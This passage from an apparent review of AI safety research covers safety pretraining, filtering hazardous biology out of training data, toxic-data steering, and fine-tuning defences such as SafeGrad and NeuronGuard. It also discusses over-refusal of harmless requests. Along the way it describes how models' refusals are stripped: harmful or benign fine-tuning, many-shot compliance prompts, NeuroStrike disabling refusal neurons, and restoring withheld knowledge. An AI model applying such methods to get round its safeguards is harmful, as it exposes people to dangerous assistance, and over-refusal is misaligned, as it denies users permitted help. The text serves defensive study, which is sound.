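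Self-improving pretraining gives quality and safety equal weight, which fixes the trade-off between them before training starts. Its runs for quality, factuality and safety used different rewards and partly different data, so they can't be used to map the trade-offs among the three goals. A developer who wanted a different balance would have to change the reward and train again.

Tan and colleagues recognise that a fixed preference for safe text is sometimes unwanted, for example when a screenwriter needs dialogue for a villain. They suggest training on both safe and unsafe cases with a control token to switch between them, which they think might be better than removing the model's ability to write unsafe text. This would combine the judge's training signal with the switch already used in conditional training, and it would carry the same risk that the wrong person uses the switch.

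## What happens when harmful pretraining text is removed, rewritten or labelled?

A developer who does not want a model to write something can leave that kind of text out of pretraining. Filtering needs no markers or judge during training, and a clever prompt cannot draw out what the model never learned. But a model learns to recognise things from the same text that teaches it to produce them. A model that has read no racist abuse may not recognise when a request invites some, and one that has read nothing about poisons cannot help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Filtering also reduced capability more than conditional training did in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. Developers can instead rewrite harmful text so that it explains the harm, or keep the text and label it.

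### Scoring and rewriting web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined all three approaches in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, following the recipe of the open model SmolLM2.

GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two cheaper scorers then rated the rest: Qwen 2.5-7B, given the same instructions, and a small classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Each page received the higher of its two scores. This misses fewer harmful pages but flags more harmless ones. Automatic scorers can badly overestimate harm. Llama-3.1-8B, another candidate scorer, gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because of a supposed "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

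Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context, using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. The rewriting kept the facts but changed their presentation. It produced more than 100 billion tokens.

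The most harmful pages, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The speakers have varied names and occupations, so the refusals are not tied to the words "User" and "Assistant". Llama then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of each case, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

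### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

The labelling method inserts a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in passages that the scorers marked as unsafe. The tags take up 5% of the passage's length and never appear in safe text. Unlike the markers in conditional training, which come before each sentence, a harmfulness tag can appear anywhere in an unsafe passage, so the model has to predict it from the text so far. An ideal model would give it a probability of roughly

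$$p(\text{tag}\mid y) \approx 0.05\; P(\text{unsafe}\mid y),$$

where $y$ is the text up to that point. The tag's probability is therefore a running estimate of whether the text is turning harmful.

SafeBeam uses this estimate while the model writes. It modifies beam search, a standard method that develops the $k$ most probable partial answers side by side. At each step, SafeBeam extends every partial answer with several likely next tokens and computes the probability that a harmfulness tag would follow each extension. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the $k$ most probable of the rest. Here is an invented step with $k=2$:

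| Extension | Probability of the text | Probability of a tag next | Implied chance that the text is unsafe | Does SafeBeam keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 4% | 80% | no |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5% | 10% | yes |
| C | 0.20 | 3% | 60% | no |
| D | 0.10 | 0.2% | 4% | yes |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. SafeBeam keeps B and D, giving up some probability for safety.

SafeBeam's rule compares extensions only with one another, so it would discard two of the four, perhaps including the best, even if all were harmless. If all four were harmful, it would still keep the two that looked least harmful. A fixed cut-off would avoid both problems, but a badly chosen one would cause over-refusal or let harmful text through. SafeBeam also adds computation at every step, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch it off.

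### Attack success before and after benign fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three points. Before instruction tuning, a model only continues text, so they turned harmful requests into passages for it to complete. The standard model completed 44% of these passages harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

Both models then had the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusals, except that the safety-pretrained model also saw some tagged answers. The two looked similar after this stage, and the paper describes both attack success rates as near zero. However, it also reports that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled at the next step, which implies that it started at about 10%.

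The last step was benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, here the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The standard model's attack success rate rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's was 8.4%. A developer who tested both models straight after instruction tuning would have seen little reason to prefer the safety-pretrained one.

Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time, again measuring attack success after training on GSM8K:

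| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + harmfulness tags | about 8% | – |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But the difference is only five points and could partly be chance if each row comes from a single training run. The later rows show a larger and steadier improvement. Each change builds on the ones before it, so these rows do not show how much a later change such as moral education would achieve alone.

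The refusal dialogues also complicate the comparison because they resemble the refusals used in instruction tuning. The safety-pretrained models were therefore trained on far more examples of refusal, and from an earlier stage.

Maini and colleagues argue that tags have to be present during pretraining. Using them only in instruction tuning left the attack success rate at about 30%, almost four times that of the model pretrained with them. But that model was also trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, which lowered the rate to 20% without tags. Adding tags in pretraining lowered it further to about 8%, while adding them only in instruction tuning lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%. Tags still helped more in pretraining, but by less than the fourfold difference suggests.

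Safety pretraining barely changes average scores on standard tests, but this is weak evidence that it leaves the model's abilities intact. Scores were between 27% and 29% on MMLU, which has four choices per question, and about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five. These are little or no better than guessing, so neither test could show a loss of ability. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7% with refusals and moral education, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 33.3%. The comparison also leaves out the model with tags, which had the best safety result.

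The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction reports "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its results section shows no loss of helpfulness. The test used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. The safety-pretrained models were, if anything, more helpful than the standard one.

### Withholding hazardous knowledge

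Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor how people use it, so a safeguard has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

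They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion of web text and 50 billion in a midtraining phase with more scientific papers and instructions. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

The filter has two stages. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical vocabulary from 15,231 scientific papers on the subjects to be withheld, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This text search takes almost no compute, and it cleared over 90% of documents. A small classifier can then check the remaining documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. With the classifier in use throughout, filtering added 0.83% to the training compute.

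In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Used alone, it removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. Adding the classifier in midtraining reduced the share removed at that stage to 5.0%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

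| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
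| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 25%, and the filtered models did no better than that when the choices were hidden and they had to judge each answer separately. They did better when the choices were visible, perhaps because the choices contain clues. On the original test, for example, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The multiple-choice column already leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the choices alone.

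General ability hardly changed. The apparent gains in the last column come mostly from the last-word test LAMBADA, where scores ranged from 47% to 54% with no obvious relation to the filter. With the blocklist alone, the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. This is a more convincing test of whether filtering reduces general ability than the one in *Safety Pretraining*, because these models scored well above chance on MMLU. But they were still weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. That model scored 43% on the version without guessable questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on far more data, scored 65%.

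### Can an attacker put the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the safeguard lasts by training the filtered models on scientific papers about the subjects that had been filtered out. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two processors. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. The filtered models were the most resistant to every kind of tampering, except when the attacker directly altered the activations and the test was multiple choice. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Maini and colleagues found the same weakness in refusals taught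 only by instruction tuning.

Resistance to 10,000 steps does not make a model safe from every attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good training data to be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make, and data on truly dangerous methods may be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of this data an attacker would need.

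An attacker who already has the information can also put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use facts in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination protected against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

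How much this matters depends on who supplies the text. Someone who has found the right paper gains less from a model that can summarise it than from one that knows the whole field. The weakness could be useful in a model that stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else, which would let the developer adjust the trade-off after training.

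O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting, but with the opposite aim from Maini and colleagues. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers to make them false, then used the false versions in midtraining. This did not protect the models better than filtering alone, and it often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess well.

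### Adding offensive text on purpose

Removing harmful text helped in *Deep Ignorance*, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, got better results by adding toxic text, mainly insults and abuse. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, a worse result could not come from having less of it. They trained each version twice.

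Their argument concerns how a model represents concepts internally. A network can represent a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i} |v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

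Suppose a developer makes a model less toxic by pushing its activations away from the toxicity direction. An entanglement of 0.8 means that 80% of the push also affects some other concept. Lowering the entanglement to 0.4 reduces that share to 40%, so the developer can push harder before damaging anything else. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 features, the features from a rare data source were highly entangled, but became less entangled as the network was trained on more of that source.

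Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B by training simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, a statistically significant difference. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads that were especially accurate. Those heads matter for steering, which pushes the activations of the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

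The table compares models trained on data containing no 4chan text with models trained on data containing 10%. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, an automatic rating service, and run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts. The next-token loss on ordinary web text indicates any decline in general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
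|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

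The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Higher shares increased toxicity, but it stayed below the level reached with no 4chan text.

Steering at a given strength damages the model trained on 4chan text more than the clean model, so comparing the two at equal strength exaggerates the advantage of the 4chan text. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With weak steering, the 10% model beats the clean model with medium steering on all three measures. With medium steering, it does much better on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering (8.2 against 19.8), slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), and has about the same loss. The 4chan text therefore improves the trade-off,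 though less clearly when steering is stronger.

The benefit also varies by training method, and is large for DPO but very small for supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tried two ways of labelling each pretraining sentence with its toxicity. These lowered ToxiGen scores to 22.0 and 19.0, but RealToxicityPrompts scores only to 28.3 and 30.1. The weakly steered 10% model did better on both benchmarks and had a lower loss.

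In another test, an automated attack searched for text strings that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. That is a difference of 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. The evidence that 4chan text helps is much stronger for reducing abusive language than for preventing dangerous assistance.

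### Do the studies conflict?

O'Brien and colleagues propose reconciling the results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, such as how a particular technique works, is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents cannot work it out. A propensity, such as being abusive or trying to help with any request, needs no special facts. A model can pick it up from very little text, so filtering cannot keep it out, and the model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

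One experiment compared two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on 3,900 examples of requests and harmful answers. It was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking protected both models well.

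This supports the distinction and resembles the result with the biology abstracts. In both cases the prompt supplies what the filter removed. An attacker can restore a propensity with a few examples, which fit in any prompt, but restoring a body of technical knowledge takes thousands of documents, or at least the right one. On this view, filtering works best when the missing material would take a long time to put back, and it would do little to protect a secret that can be stated in one sentence.

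The studies also measure different things. Attack success rates count how often a model complies, even if its answers wouldn't work, while WMDP-Bio tests a model's knowledge, including knowledge it would refuse to share. A filtered model that complies but gives useless instructions would look unsafe on attack success rate and safe on WMDP-Bio. A knowledgeable model that refuses would get the opposite results, until someone trained the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues didn't instruction-tune their main models, so their study has no results on refusal or over-refusal.

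Offensive text and dangerous technical text also need different remedies. Maini and colleagues' rewriting deliberately preserves facts, which suits the history of lynching but not a dangerous laboratory method. A developer could withhold a narrow set of technical documents and rewrite or label offensive ones, but none of the three studies tests this combination.

Many harms fit neither category. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes little more than the ability to write a good email, so there is no separate body of text to remove. Writing malicious software takes technical knowledge, but defenders also need much of that knowledge, and vocabulary may be less helpful for identifying the harmful text than it is for hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think their method could work in other fields but tested it in only one.

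The distinction also remains a hypothesis because the three teams used models of different sizes, different amounts of text and different attacks, any of which might explain part of the disagreement. To test it directly, researchers could train the same model separately on four versions of one corpus, with technical documents removed, offensive text removed, both removed or neither. They would then measure each resulting model's knowledge, compliance and over-refusal before and after fine-tuning.

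### What developers report

O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it or how they judged the result, so outsiders cannot tell what trade-off a developer has made.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows this pattern. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its developers removed duplicate text, sexual content and unnecessary personal data. They give no figure for the share removed and no comparison with an unfiltered model, so any loss of capability from these filters is unknown. They say future filters will target individual harms.

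These filters would not be expected to limit hazardous knowledge, and Beam has a lot of it. It scored 52% on 107 text-only questions about practical virology, while human experts scored 21%. Reflection AI relies mainly on post-training to prevent misuse. In its own conversational tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI rates the added biological risk of releasing Beam as limited because comparable open models are already available. This rating leaves open whether Beam's refusals would survive the kind of fine-tuning that undid refusals in Maini and colleagues' standard model.

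## How can fine-tuning on a new task preserve safety?

Companies often take a model that already refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it on their own data for tasks such as answering customers or sorting documents. The new loss covers only the new task, so it doesn't penalize the model for losing its refusals.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied how fine-tuning affects the safety of Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They found that even benign, widely used datasets weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did, so a customer can end up with an unsafe model without intending to.

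The effect can be large, as in Maini and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics problems, and very little data can cause it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which 100 benign examples severely degraded a model's safety. Some of that work searched for the most damaging examples, so 100 ordinary ones would probably do less damage. Toxicity filters don't help, because the examples contain nothing toxic.

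Researchers disagree about why refusals are so easy to lose. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two explanations: safety training is brittle, or the original model resists it.

Fine-tuning can also distort safety measurements. A model trained to label film reviews may reply "negative" to a request for a poison recipe. An automatic judge would count that reply as safe, so the attack success rate would be low because the model had lost the ability to answer.

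The recent tests of remedies described below use open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to frontier models.

### Adding safety examples to the data

The simplest method is to add some harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, to the fine-tuning data. The loss then includes safety again as a second objective, weighted by its share of the examples.

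In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when customers send harmful data to a company that fine-tunes models for them. Each simulated customer supplied 1,000 examples. Most came from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, but between 5% and 25% were harmful requests with harmful answers. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open Google chat model, then used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to check the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests.

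Without any defence, the attack success rate was 34.9% when 5% of the data (50 examples) were harmful, and 53.8% when 25% (250 examples) were. Mixing in 100 safety examples lowered these rates to 3.1% and 37.5%. The number needed seems to depend on how many harmful examples there are. One hundred were enough to offset 50 harmful examples, but with 100 harmful examples the attack success rate was 16.7%. Yi and colleagues did not test whether more safety examples would have offset 250 harmful ones. A provider would also have to guess how many to add, because it doesn't know what share of a customer's data is harmful.

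Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), who proposed adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made models substantially safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. If every example about poison ends in a refusal, the data doesn't show the model which questions about poison to answer. Adding harmless requests that look dangerous, with helpful answers, would help it learn the difference.

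Yi and colleagues' tests don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Linux process. Their accuracy scores show that the fine-tuned model can still label film reviews, but this is little evidence of whether it would answer those requests.

### Correcting the task gradient

SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues published in August 2025, keeps the customer's task and safety as separate losses. At each step it computes a gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ from a batch of the customer's data and a gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ from a batch of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, it applies PCGrad's projection, but only to the task gradient. With $g'_{\text{task}}$ standing for the task gradient after any correction, the update direction is

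$$d = g'_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight on safety and is 1 by default.

In the earlier example, the task gradient is $(3,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1,1)$. SafeGrad projects the task gradient to $(1.5,1.5)$ and adds the unchanged safety gradient, which gives $(0.5,2.5)$. The inner product of this step is 1.5 with the task gradient and 2 with the safety gradient, so a small step lowers both losses. PCGrad's step, $(1.5,2.5)$, gave 4.5 and 1, so SafeGrad makes less progress on the task and more on safety.

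Safety always improves to first order, because the corrected task gradient is perpendicular to the safety gradient. Task performance isn't guaranteed to improve. In the example, the original task gradient's inner product with the step is $4.5-3\rho$, so the task loss would rise if $\rho$ were above 1.5.

SafeGrad also replaces the usual loss on refusals. For a set of harmful requests $x$, it compares the model with a frozen copy from before fine-tuning:

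$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. This KL loss depends on the probability of every possible token, while the usual loss depends only on the token in the example.

If the original model begins a refusal with "I" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 39% and "Sure" 1%, and fine-tuning swaps the last two probabilities, the model becomes far more likely to comply. The usual loss on an example that begins with "I" stays at 0.51, but the KL loss rises from 0 to 1.39. With only 10 safety examples, SafeGrad's attack success rate was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the usual one. The usual loss needed at least 100 examples to give comparable results.

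The table shows the attack success rate at three shares of harmful data and the SST2 accuracy averaged over all five shares that Yi and colleagues tested. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and limits how far the weights move each time. BESA trains the model to be safe when a secret trigger is present, and the provider adds the trigger to every request. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when the model is used.

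| Method | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| BESA | 5.0% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad was no better than mixing in safety examples when 5% of the data were harmful, but it kept working as that share rose. It also worked on other models, with average attack success rates of 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

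Accuracy fell by less than a point on SST2 and on AG News, a news topic classification dataset. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 60.0% with no defence to 66.2%. This may be because staying close to the original model protected mathematical skills that fine-tuning would otherwise have damaged.

The memory needed to keep two gradients is a serious obstacle in pretraining but is small here. Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. At their setting, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need only 0.4% as many trainable numbers as it has weights. The extra passes through the model still increase GPU use. SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. With the usual refusal loss instead of the KL loss, it needed 14.4, because it no longer had to run the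 frozen copy.

### How much does the projection contribute?

Yi and colleagues attribute the failure of the simpler methods to gradient conflict. They measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is the inner product divided by both lengths:

| Share of harmful data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

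The trend is clear, but the conflict is mild. Even when all the data is harmful, the gradients are almost perpendicular, and removing the conflicting part shortens the task gradient by only about 1%.

The projection could still matter if the task gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's step is the same as the uncorrected task gradient plus the safety gradient with a weight of

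$$\rho + |\cos|\,\frac{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert}.$$

If the task and safety gradients had a cosine similarity of −0.05 and equal lengths, the weight on safety would rise from 1 to 1.05. If the task gradient were 20 times as long as the safety gradient, the weight would rise to 2. Yi and colleagues don't report the lengths, but the task gradient could plausibly be much longer, because the KL loss has a small gradient while the model remains close to the original.

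SafeGrad is therefore a weighted sum whose weight on safety rises automatically with conflict. Yi and colleagues don't test it against the natural baseline, a plain weighted sum that uses the same KL loss and safety batches but no projection. Their closest baseline mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 others, so safety makes up about 9% of the training examples, whereas SafeGrad trains on a separate safety batch at each of its 1,000 steps.

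When 20% of the data were harmful, attack success was 32.7% with mixing, 11.7% with SafeGrad and the usual refusal loss, and 4.4% with SafeGrad and the KL loss. The drop from 11.7% to 4.4% comes from the change of loss, while the drop from 32.7% to 11.7% comes from the projection, the extra training on safety examples, or both.

The choice of $\rho$ made little difference. As it rose from 0.5 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 4.4% to as low as 3.4% and SST2 accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Such a small drop in accuracy suggests that the two objectives hardly compete in this test, and a plain weighted sum with a heavy weight on safety might do as well. Xin and colleagues found that a tuned weighted sum can match specialised methods, so comparing against one here is especially important.

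It is also unclear how much SafeGrad helps when the data are harmless. At 0% harmful data the average similarity was slightly positive, so the projection would often do nothing, and Yi and colleagues report no attack success rate for that case. Harmless data can still erode safety, so either some steps conflict despite the positive average, or the damage builds up in a way that doesn't show up in the inner product.

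Other results support the first explanation. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients from benign mathematics and code data mostly conflict with safety gradients. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found conflict at a large fraction of steps when they fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary SST2 data. Both papers use safety losses that differ from Yi and colleagues' KL loss and so have different gradients. The teams may therefore disagree partly because they define safety differently.

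### Correcting either gradient at random

NeuronGuard (Gao et al., August 2026) is designed to counter attacks made after fine-tuning. Some of these attacks use cleverly written prompts. Another, NeuroStrike, finds and switches off the small set of neurons that refusals mainly depend on. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this.

NeuronGuard trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when the neurons most associated with harm are set to zero. Every 200 steps, it selects these neurons by fitting a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and taking the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate harm. Its safety loss has three parts: the loss on a standard refusal, the loss on the same refusal with the selected neurons set to zero, and a KL penalty on the difference between the model's predictions with and without those neurons. As other neurons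 learn to support refusals, the classifiers select some of them too, and further training spreads the refusal behaviour across more neurons.

When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, projects it and leaves the other unchanged. Gao and colleagues argue that this favours neither objective over time and that both make progress in directions that don't oppose each other. The worked example shows that an individual step can still do harm:

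| Step | Direction | Inner product with task gradient | Inner product with safety gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| Correct both (PCGrad) | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 |
| Correct the task gradient (SafeGrad) | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct the safety gradient | (3, 1) | 9 | −2 |
| NeuronGuard's average | (1.75, 1.75) | 5.25 | 0 |

If NeuronGuard corrects the safety gradient, the full task gradient stays in the sum, and the safety loss rises faster than it would with the plain sum. Averaged over NeuronGuard's random choice of which gradient to correct, the safety loss neither rises nor falls. These results depend on the example's strong conflict and long task gradient. At a similarity of −0.05, correcting the safety gradient would raise the safety loss only if the task gradient were at least about 20 times as long as the safety gradient. Still, the random choice gives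 a weaker guarantee than SafeGrad's rule, which could matter for safety.

Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, fine-tuning each on 2,000 examples from one of four tasks. The safety data were 750 harmful and 750 harmless requests. They compared NeuronGuard with six other defences, not including SafeGrad, and averaged results over ten random seeds. The table gives results for Llama on SST2, including versions of NeuronGuard with parts removed. Of the other defences, SafeNeuron was the strongest against NeuroStrike. It freezes a fixed set of safety neurons during preference tuning.

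| Defence | Attack success, five prompt attacks | Attack success, NeuroStrike | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15–35% | 89% | 93% |
| SafeNeuron | 3–7% | 22% | 87% |
| NeuronGuard, ordinary refusal loss only | 7–11% | 71% | 92% |
| NeuronGuard, no projection | 10–15% | 80% | 59% |
| NeuronGuard, both gradients projected | 6–17% | 22% | 66% |
| NeuronGuard | 0–1% | 4% | 92% |

Training on refusals alone defended against most of the prompt attacks, which supports adding safety examples. Switching neurons off during training helped mainly against NeuroStrike. Across all models and tasks, NeuronGuard's accuracy was one to seven points lower than that of fine-tuning with no defence, with the largest drop on mathematics for the Qwen model.

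The result without projection is puzzling because the model did badly at both objectives. SST2 has two possible answers, so 59% is not far above guessing, and the model was nearly as easy to attack with NeuroStrike as one with no defence. A poor balance between the objectives would normally leave the model good at one of them, so this result suggests that the training itself went wrong, perhaps because the learning rate didn't suit the plain sum. Gao and colleagues varied the weight on safety only with the projection in place.

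The paper attributes the poor result from projecting both gradients to the update becoming too small. However, projection shortens a gradient by only 13% at a similarity of −0.5, which seems too little to explain a fall from 92% to 66%. The ablation shows that the random version worked best under one set of training conditions, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of well-tuned versions.

NeuronGuard's running time depends on how often it searches for safety neurons. On two H100 processors, fine-tuning took 2,628 seconds with a search every 50 steps, 829 seconds with one every 200, and 619 seconds with one every 800. However, searching only every 800 steps left NeuroStrike with a 26% success rate. Gao and colleagues say that NeuronGuard requires the same order of magnitude of computation as fine-tuning with no defence, and it adds no computation when the model is in use.

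Attackers who knew how NeuronGuard works succeeded in 9% of cases after five rounds of finding and removing safety neurons, compared with 83% against an undefended model. The theorem about NeuronGuard is less informative than these tests. It proves, under several assumptions, that NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate, which doesn't guarantee that the rate itself falls.

NeuronGuard could be especially prone to over-refusal. It trains the model to give the same refusal to every harmful request, and uses harmless requests only to train the classifiers. The safety loss doesn't reward the model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and Gao and colleagues report no test of such requests.

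### Resolving conflicts between languages

Hoang and colleagues (June 2026) provide a better test of whether correcting gradients helps in fine-tuning, although safety was not one of their goals. Besides running the eight-language experiments described earlier, they fine-tuned the same four base models to translate between English and Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai and Tamil, again correcting the gradients block by block.

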